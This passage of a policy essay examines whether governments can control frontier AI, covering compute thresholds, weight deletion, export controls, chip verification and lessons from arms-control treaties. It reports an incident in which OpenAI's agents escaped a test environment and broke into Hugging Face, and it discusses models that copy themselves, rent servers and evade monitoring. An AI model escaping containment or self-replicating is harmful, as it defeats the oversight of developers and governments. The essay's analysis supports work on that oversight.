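| Training thresholds | Continued gains in efficiency; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer | Training spread over many sites; failure of the limits on research | |
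| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

All five developments in the "almost impossible" column involve knowledge or files. A government can search for hidden chips or reverse its position on inspections, but it cannot make engineers forget a better training method.

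The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He does not estimate how likely any of the 15 developments is, so his list explains how control could fail but not how close it is to failing. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and he helped write the draft agreement on which the regime is based. Fewer of these developments would prevent a government with more modest aims from achieving them. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that want only legal liability or company safety reports.

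Barnett also concedes that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it. He concludes from this that governments should act early. But this uncertainty also makes premise 5 hard to test, because nobody can show that governments have passed the point of no return or that they are still far from it.

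### Why a copy is harder to control than a training run

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. If a copy runs on eight GPUs, the 100,000 GPUs used to train the model could run 12,500 copies at once, and someone with a single eight-GPU server could run one. To stop people using a dangerous model that already exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

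Deleting the model would not settle the matter. Suppose a government trains a model, decides that it is too dangerous and erases it in front of foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still have several reasons to doubt that it was gone:

- Developers make many copies in the ordinary course of training, on different chips, and save the weights at regular intervals.
- A model of one terabyte can leave the building over a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours.
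- Tamper-proof logs would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker might work out the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use.
- The developer is best placed to steal the weights and may have the strongest motive.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors who arrive after training may be too late, so his regime concentrates on preventing training. If a company publishes the weights, thousands of people may download them. A model that could earn money, rent servers and copy itself would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he doubts that even those would be enough.

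He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to cover a model that could cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that people could modify to do either. He assumes no existing model qualifies, but this is becoming debatable. In November 2026, METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic also had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power.

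Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On either estimate, though, current models may be helping considerably to build their successors. If those successors turn out to be dangerous, by Barnett's definition governments should already be monitoring how companies run their models as well as how they train them.

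### How a training threshold wears out

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a capability takes C operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t operations after t years.

Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 10^26 operations, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. After three years, training takes 10^26 divided by 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed does roughly 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. It would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, to train the model at first, but only about two weeks three years later.

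Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to find and monitor much smaller clusters, which are more numerous and easier to hide. How soon this happens depends heavily on where the rate of improvement falls in Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years | Time on the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 15 weeks |
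| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2 weeks |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 19 minutes |

The last row is not a plausible forecast. The estimate of 60 comes from a colleague of Barnett's and is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match earlier top models falls. That is the right quantity for a threshold, but there is little reason to expect such a fast rate to last three years.

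The example also assumes that a small cluster benefits from new methods as much as a large one. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many methods help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical illustration, a design that activates only part of the model at a time saves about 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Rates of progress measured in the largest laboratories may therefore overstate how fast small operators are catching up.

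There is new evidence that compute thresholds are already out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

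California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule on model weights used the same number. If that rule had survived, it would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic's largest models may still have crossed the threshold, since Kaplan's statement was about most of that year's models, not all.

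In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that the better methods of 2026 would cut this to 10^26. The threshold is becoming less effective, but if Nesov is right, a small operator with the cluster of 1,000 chips would still need eight years to train a model as good as Fable 5.

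### Could governments measure something other than compute?

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, this measure reflects improvements in algorithms, because a more efficient method lowers the loss for the same compute.

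However, a limit on loss has a different gap, because it does not cover reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage at all. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe.

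Anthropic would prefer to base limits on a combination of tests of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. It would also give independent evaluators access to laboratories' internal processes. Unlike a compute threshold, such limits would not become obsolete as algorithms improve. But officials would need to see inside the laboratories, and the US government has little legal right to do so. Counting chips requires much less cooperation from the companies.

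### Training across many small sites

A developer might also avoid a threshold by dividing the work among sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. In distributed training, each site can work on its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so far less data has to travel. Barnett cites recent research by frontier companies on these methods. A smaller group has trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, using the computers of participants who did not need to trust one another.

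In principle, a hundred clusters like the one in the example could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, although no single site would look like a frontier data centre. Real runs would be slower because the sites would lose time coordinating. Distributed training makes a large project harder to see from above, but it does not hide the purchase of the 100,000 chips the operator would still need.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller clusters. They could ask internet providers to look for telltale data patterns, though Barnett warns that a competent adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. Each measure would make the regime more intrusive, and some would affect people who use small clusters for harmless work.

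### What export law can do after publication

Export controls work best while a company still holds the only copy of a model's weights. A government can then require a licence before the company sends the weights abroad, or order it to cut off foreign customers, as the US government did in June. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export law can still reduce the risks after the weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

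American export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so officials usually cannot require an export license for a model that anyone can download freely. A ban on publishing weights would face the constitutional objections described earlier.

Officials can still restrict what a user needs besides the model file. They can refuse licences for advanced chips, limit rentals of computing power and stop companies from providing technical help or unpublished new versions. These measures could seriously hinder a foreign company that wants to serve millions of customers or train a better model from the published one. They would do little against a criminal group that already owns one suitable server.

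### How far open-weight models trail

When a capability first appears in a closed model, a government can control it by giving orders to a few companies until an open-weight model has it too. If a closed model learned to find a new kind of software flaw in January and open-weight models took four months to catch up, officials would have until May to get important systems repaired.

Estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 tests, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, knowingly or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what open models can do on unfamiliar problems.

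It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The LessWrong post finds that it was smallest around January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on a different index, finds that the gap peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks.

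A company that sells closed models may only need to stay ahead of open ones, but a government also has to worry about what open models can do, however far behind they are. An open model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous when a better closed model exists, although defenders with the better model may be able to repair the grid's software first.

Open models have spread partly because of Chinese policy. In his July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. If it told companies to keep their best models private, the lag would probably grow.

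### Chips are still concentrated

Barnett's own evidence on hardware supports a more optimistic view. Chip production is still concentrated in a few factories, and new methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. He therefore thinks governments can track new chips far more easily than those already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and its ownership has become more concentrated since early 2024.

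However, even one per cent of the world's AI chips, estimated at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, is 171,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days. Smugglers have probably already moved more than that into China. Barnett proposes having small buyers rent computing power through the cloud instead of buying chips, and building chips that report their location. Governments could adopt both measures without limiting AI development now.

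Compute also affects how fast algorithms improve, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplied the available labour by ten and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If a government also cut research compute to a tenth, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. These figures rest on assumed exponents, and a different model would give different numbers. But if the general relationship holds, governments can restrict the chips available for research to slow the progress that makes their thresholds outdated. Kaplan, too, regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, despite the efficiency of the recent Claude models.

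### State laws are expanding

Legal powers over frontier developers are growing as well. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In 2026 California also created a public registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. The federal government has acquired something close to a licensing system without a new statute.

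California may go much further. On 18 November its officials recommended mandatory safety standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and use. They also proposed letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt these recommendations, state officials will gain authority over research inside AI laboratories, where the US government has so far had very little.

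New authority does not always give governments effective control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but California officials decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The November recommendations would expand the duty to report incidents and require companies to prove that they can shut down their models.

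## Does weak national control make a global AI agreement unworkable?

Governments have made useful treaties about pollution, trade and chemicals without controlling every factory or trader. This weakens the argument that an AI agreement would be futile because a government can't keep a promise about something it doesn't control at home. Weak control makes an agreement unworkable only if it allows more violations than the agreement can tolerate, or if other members cannot detect them. The United States and China could probably stop the largest training runs on their own territory if their leaders chose to. They would find it much harder to check on each other, because some of the methods they would need do not exist yet.

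### How a treaty reaches a company

Some treaties need to control only the behaviour of the states that join them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only states test nuclear weapons, and even the poorest state can refrain from testing them.

Many modern treaties are harder to keep because they require governments to change what companies and private citizens do. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes a law, detailed regulations, technical experts and money. Even rich countries fall short. The main nuclear exporters had agreed not to sell sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons, yet inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's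 bomb programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

An AI agreement would be harder to carry out than one that restricts only governments, because private companies train most frontier models. A limit on training would require the US government to pass and enforce a law, and only that law would bind Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

### What a state owes its neighbours

International law already gives states some duties when people on their territory harm other countries, but a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions. A company's conduct is attributed to the state, meaning it counts as the state's own, if the company is exercising governmental powers granted by law, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or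 control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

The International Court of Justice applies a strict test of control. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States was not legally responsible for the abuses of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, the United States would not be responsible for a model that a private laboratory built on its own initiative, though it might be responsible for one built on the Pentagon's instructions.

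A state must also take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states, a duty known as due diligence. The leading case is Corfu Channel, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges accepted that a government does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory, but they let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled access to direct evidence.

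Due diligence is a duty to try, and it requires more of states that can do more. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken a related duty to prevent genocide, because it had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces that committed the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica and did not use it. The court did not attribute the killings themselves to Serbia.

A government that could not have known about a dangerous training run might therefore have a good defence. One that had been warned and could order a shutdown, as the US government did in June 2026, would struggle to excuse doing nothing. But a duty that excuses governments when they are genuinely unable to act cannot guarantee that nobody builds a dangerous model, and courts usually rule years after the harm. An AI treaty would have to specify what each government must do, such as registering data centres and admitting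 inspectors.

### Why states break agreements

Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers who had both served in government, doubted that states often break treaties deliberately. They cited a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only forty notable cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. They thought three other causes were more common:

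- Ambiguity: A 1972 treaty on missile defence required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguable, and then one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from it, which was not.
- Lack of capacity: Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricted. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures.
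- Time: A country may need years to change its industry, so it can appear to be in breach while it is moving in the right direction.

On this account, weak control is a common problem that other members can help fix with money and technical assistance. Chayes and Chayes also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on the treaty's purpose. They admitted that nobody can prove that states generally keep their promises, but considered it a useful working assumption.

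Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states comply because most treaties require little of them. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. Its orchestras make about as few mistakes in concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts, so she concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. But her district's orchestras may be playing easier music. The 1979 US-Soviet treaty SALT II, for example, limited missile launchers but let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly in line with what both had already planned.

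They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The countries can sustain a 5 per cent cut if each threatens to answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer punishments. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

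The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 demanded a lot of its members, and they cheated. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. All three governments were able to weigh their ships, so a lack of technical ability doesn't explain the violations.

Governments have so far committed to very little in international agreements on AI. Chesterman describes these agreements as overwhelmingly non-binding, and cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important initiatives and a hundred had joined none. Governments' compliance with such agreements would be poor evidence that they would obey a halt to frontier training, which would be among the most demanding commitments any of them had made.

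A country that can't trace its chips, such as Malaysia, needs records and technical help, but a government willing to hide a training run to get ahead needs to believe that others would discover and punish it. The argument that weak national control makes an agreement futile is mainly about inability, which help can reduce. Downs and his colleagues identify a more serious obstacle, which is that a government with perfect control over its companies may still decide to cheat.

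### Winning approval at home

Before a state can keep or break an agreement, its leaders have to get it accepted. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home whose consent they need. He called the range of deals that could win this consent a country's win-set. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

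Suppose inspections were rated from 0 to 10 by how intrusive they are. The US Senate might refuse to ratify anything below 6, while Chinese leaders might be unable to persuade their security services to accept anything above 4. No level of inspection would then be acceptable in both countries, even if both presidents wanted a deal.

Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from what he called involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved at home. This is a danger for the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although President Clinton had been the first leader to sign it. Even after an AI agreement was ratified, Congress would have to pass a law that applied to the companies, which could lobby against it or challenge it in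 court.

In China, the difficulty is more likely to come afterwards, when local officials have to carry out national policy. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. The central government made progress only when it sent its own inspectors. Local officials might similarly protect a laboratory that brought their province jobs and prestige.

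The London think tank Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically unfeasible at present. It argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to sign a treaty binding an industry it can regulate alone. Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis makes inaction more damaging. However, these obstacles concern whether governments want an agreement, and a crisis could remove them without making any government better at controlling its companies.

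### Two weapons treaties compared

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons have similar aims and nearly the same members, but only one has inspectors.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Permanent staff | About 500, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague | A support unit of a few people |
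| Domestic law | Members must pass criminal laws and set up a national authority | Members must take "any necessary measures" |
| Inspections | 241 at industrial sites in 2019, as well as checks on weapons stocks | None |
| Destruction under inspection | About 72,000 tonnes, everything members had declared | None |
| Serious breaches | Syrian attacks, and poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia | The secret Soviet programme |

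The record on chemical weapons is better, but it includes long delays and serious failures. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, partly because residents near the storage sites objected to burning them. The delay suggests that states often need more time than a treaty gives them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons, including in a 2018 attack on Douma that killed 43 people. Inspectors had reported gaps in Syria's declarations for years. They could find evidence of cheating, but other states did not punish Syria enough to stop it.

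Inspectors who can account for thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons may still miss a few grams. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

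Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years discussing an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Only about half the members submit the annual reports they all agreed to provide.

The difference comes from how the weapons are made as well as from inspections. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne and makes them in industrial plants, whereas a small team can grow a dangerous germ from a single vial. Training a frontier model is more like making chemical weapons, because it needs a large site and traceable equipment, but a finished model is more like a germ, because anyone with one copy can make more. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a useful precedent for limiting training, but much less useful for controlling copies.

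### A poisoning in Pennsylvania

The domestic laws that implement a treaty matter most when the danger comes from people outside government. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but had not yet ratified it. Within weeks it criminalized making or possessing such weapons. Many governments have been slower. In 2019 only about three-fifths of the convention's members had laws that covered all the basic requirements.

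A law may also reach less far than its text suggests. *Bond v. United States* (2014) began when Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. Bond repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, read literally, covered her conduct.

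The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn an ordinary local crime, which Pennsylvania could prosecute, into a chemical weapons offence. The other three would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to her. The convention stayed in force, and prosecutors can still use the law against people who make real chemical weapons.

Congress would have a stronger claim to regulate frontier laboratories, since they do business across the country and abroad, but the case shows that such a law would need to be precise. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so joining one would not remove the First Amendment objections to restricting the publication of model weights.

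### How much control is enough?

The game of restraint and racing gives a rough idea of how reliable a rival has to be. In the version where racing alone is dangerous, a state does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half. That chance depends on two things. Let w be the probability that the rival government is willing to hold back, and d the probability that a willing government can make its companies and agencies obey. The probability of restraint is then

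p = w × d

If w is 0.9 and d is 0.5, then p is 0.45. The first state's average payoff is 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 from restraint and 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 from racing. It should race even though it is almost certain that its rival means well, so the futility conclusion is correct in this case.

If d rises to 0.8, p becomes 0.72, and restraint is worth 2.16 compared with 1.72 for racing. Restraint becomes the better choice once d exceeds about 0.56, so a government that fails to enforce its promise two times in five can still be a good enough partner.

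These figures assume that the first state is certain to restrain its own companies. Dropping that assumption does not change its best choice, because if its companies defy it, it ends up racing whatever it decided. But the rival makes the same calculation about the first state. If either government has only a 0.5 chance of restraining its companies, the other should race, and the agreement fails.

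Verification can make up for some of this weakness. Suppose a state that holds back has a chance v of noticing a violation early enough to join the race, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice when

p > (1 − v) / (2 − v)

Without verification, the threshold for p is still one half. If v is 0.5, the threshold drops to one third, and the unreliable rival with a p of 0.45 becomes an acceptable partner. Fear of being left behind raises the threshold. If holding back alone is worth −3, the threshold without verification is 0.8, so even a p of 0.72 is too low. A v of 0.5 reduces that threshold to two-thirds, and restraint is again the better choice at a p of 0.72.

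The game's probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure a rival's willingness that precisely. But the game shows that imperfect control alone doesn't make an agreement fail, and that a state needs to trust its rival less if it can detect violations.

### Would America comply while China cheated?

Some opponents of a treaty fear that China's government has too much control over its companies rather than too little. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because American courts and officials would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. In their view, the treaty would slow China's competitors while China caught up.

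They compare China to Germany, which broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, and to the Soviet Union. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published their article, adds that Washington tends to keep honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) likewise expect such agreements never to bind illiberal states.

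This is a strong objection to an agreement without inspections, but it does not support the claim that governments are too weak to carry one out. It assumes that the American government can make its companies comply and that the Chinese government can choose whether to make its own companies comply. In the game, the objection concerns w, the chance that China is willing. If w is only 0.5, even perfect control over its companies could not raise p above 0.5.

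There is some historical support for this fear. The Soviet germ weapons programme was deliberate cheating on a huge scale, under a treaty with no inspections. But countries under the rule of law also bend their commitments. In the 1970s the United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters during construction, although it had promised not to deliberately hide them from Soviet satellites.

The Soviet Union complied better with arms control agreements when violations were easier to detect. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, while each country's inspectors watched the other. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

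Dodge and Hochberg think inspections cannot work for AI, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing attack without any change that an inspector could see. They are right about how people use a finished model, but a limit on training would require inspectors to find and monitor large groups of chips, which are physical objects. Enforcing the strict export controls that Dodge and Hochberg want on chips and chipmaking machines would also require officials to track much of the same equipment. The two writers could reply that the United States can impose export controls without China's consent, whereas inspections inside China would need it.

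### When inspections reveal too much

A government that intends to comply may still refuse inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country attack or outcompete the one they are inspecting.

In their model, monitoring must be thorough enough that the inspected state would expect to be caught cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would do better to abandon the deal and exploit what it had learned. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always find a deal that suited both, however tempting it was to cheat.

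Iraq shows what can happen when verifying an agreement requires more inspection than a government will accept. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. His obstruction helped convince the Americans that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

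Coe and Vaynman studied three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and they find the trade-off in all three. They expect it to be mildest when the restricted activity takes place at a few large sites, looks different from civilian work and is not close to other secrets. For example, inspectors can visit a few big plants to check that a country is not producing nuclear material, but they might have to search many military bases to check that it is not turning existing material into bombs.

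By this reasoning, states should find it easier to inspect AI training than AI use. Training takes place at a limited number of very large sites, many of which belong to commercial companies, while a finished model may be running in a military headquarters. But data centres hold secrets too, including model weights, training methods and customers' data.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and both the armed forces and the economy depend on it. Both conditions are increasingly true of AI.

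The INF Treaty shows that inspectors can learn enough to verify an agreement without full access to a site. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, but did not enter the production halls. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Politics also affects how much risk leaders will accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can persuade a state that expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

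### Checking chips and sites

A government's promise matters less if other states can check the AI chips for themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

They think states could monitor known chips reliably by gathering them in supervised data centres. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and cut the electricity as a last resort. Tracking new chips is also feasible because so few factories can make them. Several methods are available or under development, which differ in how much information they would expose.

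| Method | What inspectors learn | How much it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there | A lot | Usable now |
| Live video tours directed by an inspector | Which chips are there | Less than a visit | Fairly well established |
| Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server | Roughly where the chip is | Very little | New |
| Repeating a sample of the declared training | Whether the operator's records are true | Potentially little, if a sealed machine does the checking | Still in development |

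The ratings for the first three methods come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which treats enforcing export controls as a chance to test tools for later international agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspections as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The timing method works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. Each chip would need a secret code that could not be transferred, so that no other machine could answer for it.

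Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by asking the operator to keep detailed records of training, then repeating randomly chosen parts of it themselves. If 1 per cent of the records were false and inspectors repeated the training described in 300 of them, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95, so they would not have to examine the whole run. A sealed computer could report only whether the results matched, which could ease the trade-off between transparency and security if both sides trusted the computer.

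Researchers are working on how to verify compliance with an AI agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is about ways to record what enters and leaves a group of AI chips when the two sides do not trust the same processor. It quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was unsure about pausing dangerous AI development because China might not pause too. Reliable verification would let American leaders find out whether China had paused, though it would not make China pause.

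### Finding hidden data centres

Finding hidden chips is the hardest of the three tasks. Epoch AI had used public sources to locate data centres holding just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but might leave about a million unaccounted for.

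A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

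These figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and 10,000 could do it in just under ten months. If algorithms became six times as efficient, that ten months would fall to less than two. Informants, building permits and sales records might reveal a site that satellites missed, but smaller projects employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

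An agreement could still slow down anyone who cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips cannot stop researchers from developing forbidden methods in a secret data centre, but can stop them from using those methods on the much larger number of monitored chips. However, a few small hidden sites could defeat an agreement that had to prevent every dangerous model, so an agreement with that aim may already be unworkable.

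### What happens after inspectors find a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, who would run the inspections or what would happen to a state that broke the rules. They also leave out political and commercial objections, which may defeat an agreement before technical limits become a problem.

The response to a violation would have to be quick, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need only a month to finish its training run, and the state that owned it could then copy the model to places unknown to inspectors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, four years after the attacks that led to the decision.

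## Would a global scheme take control from nations or give it back?

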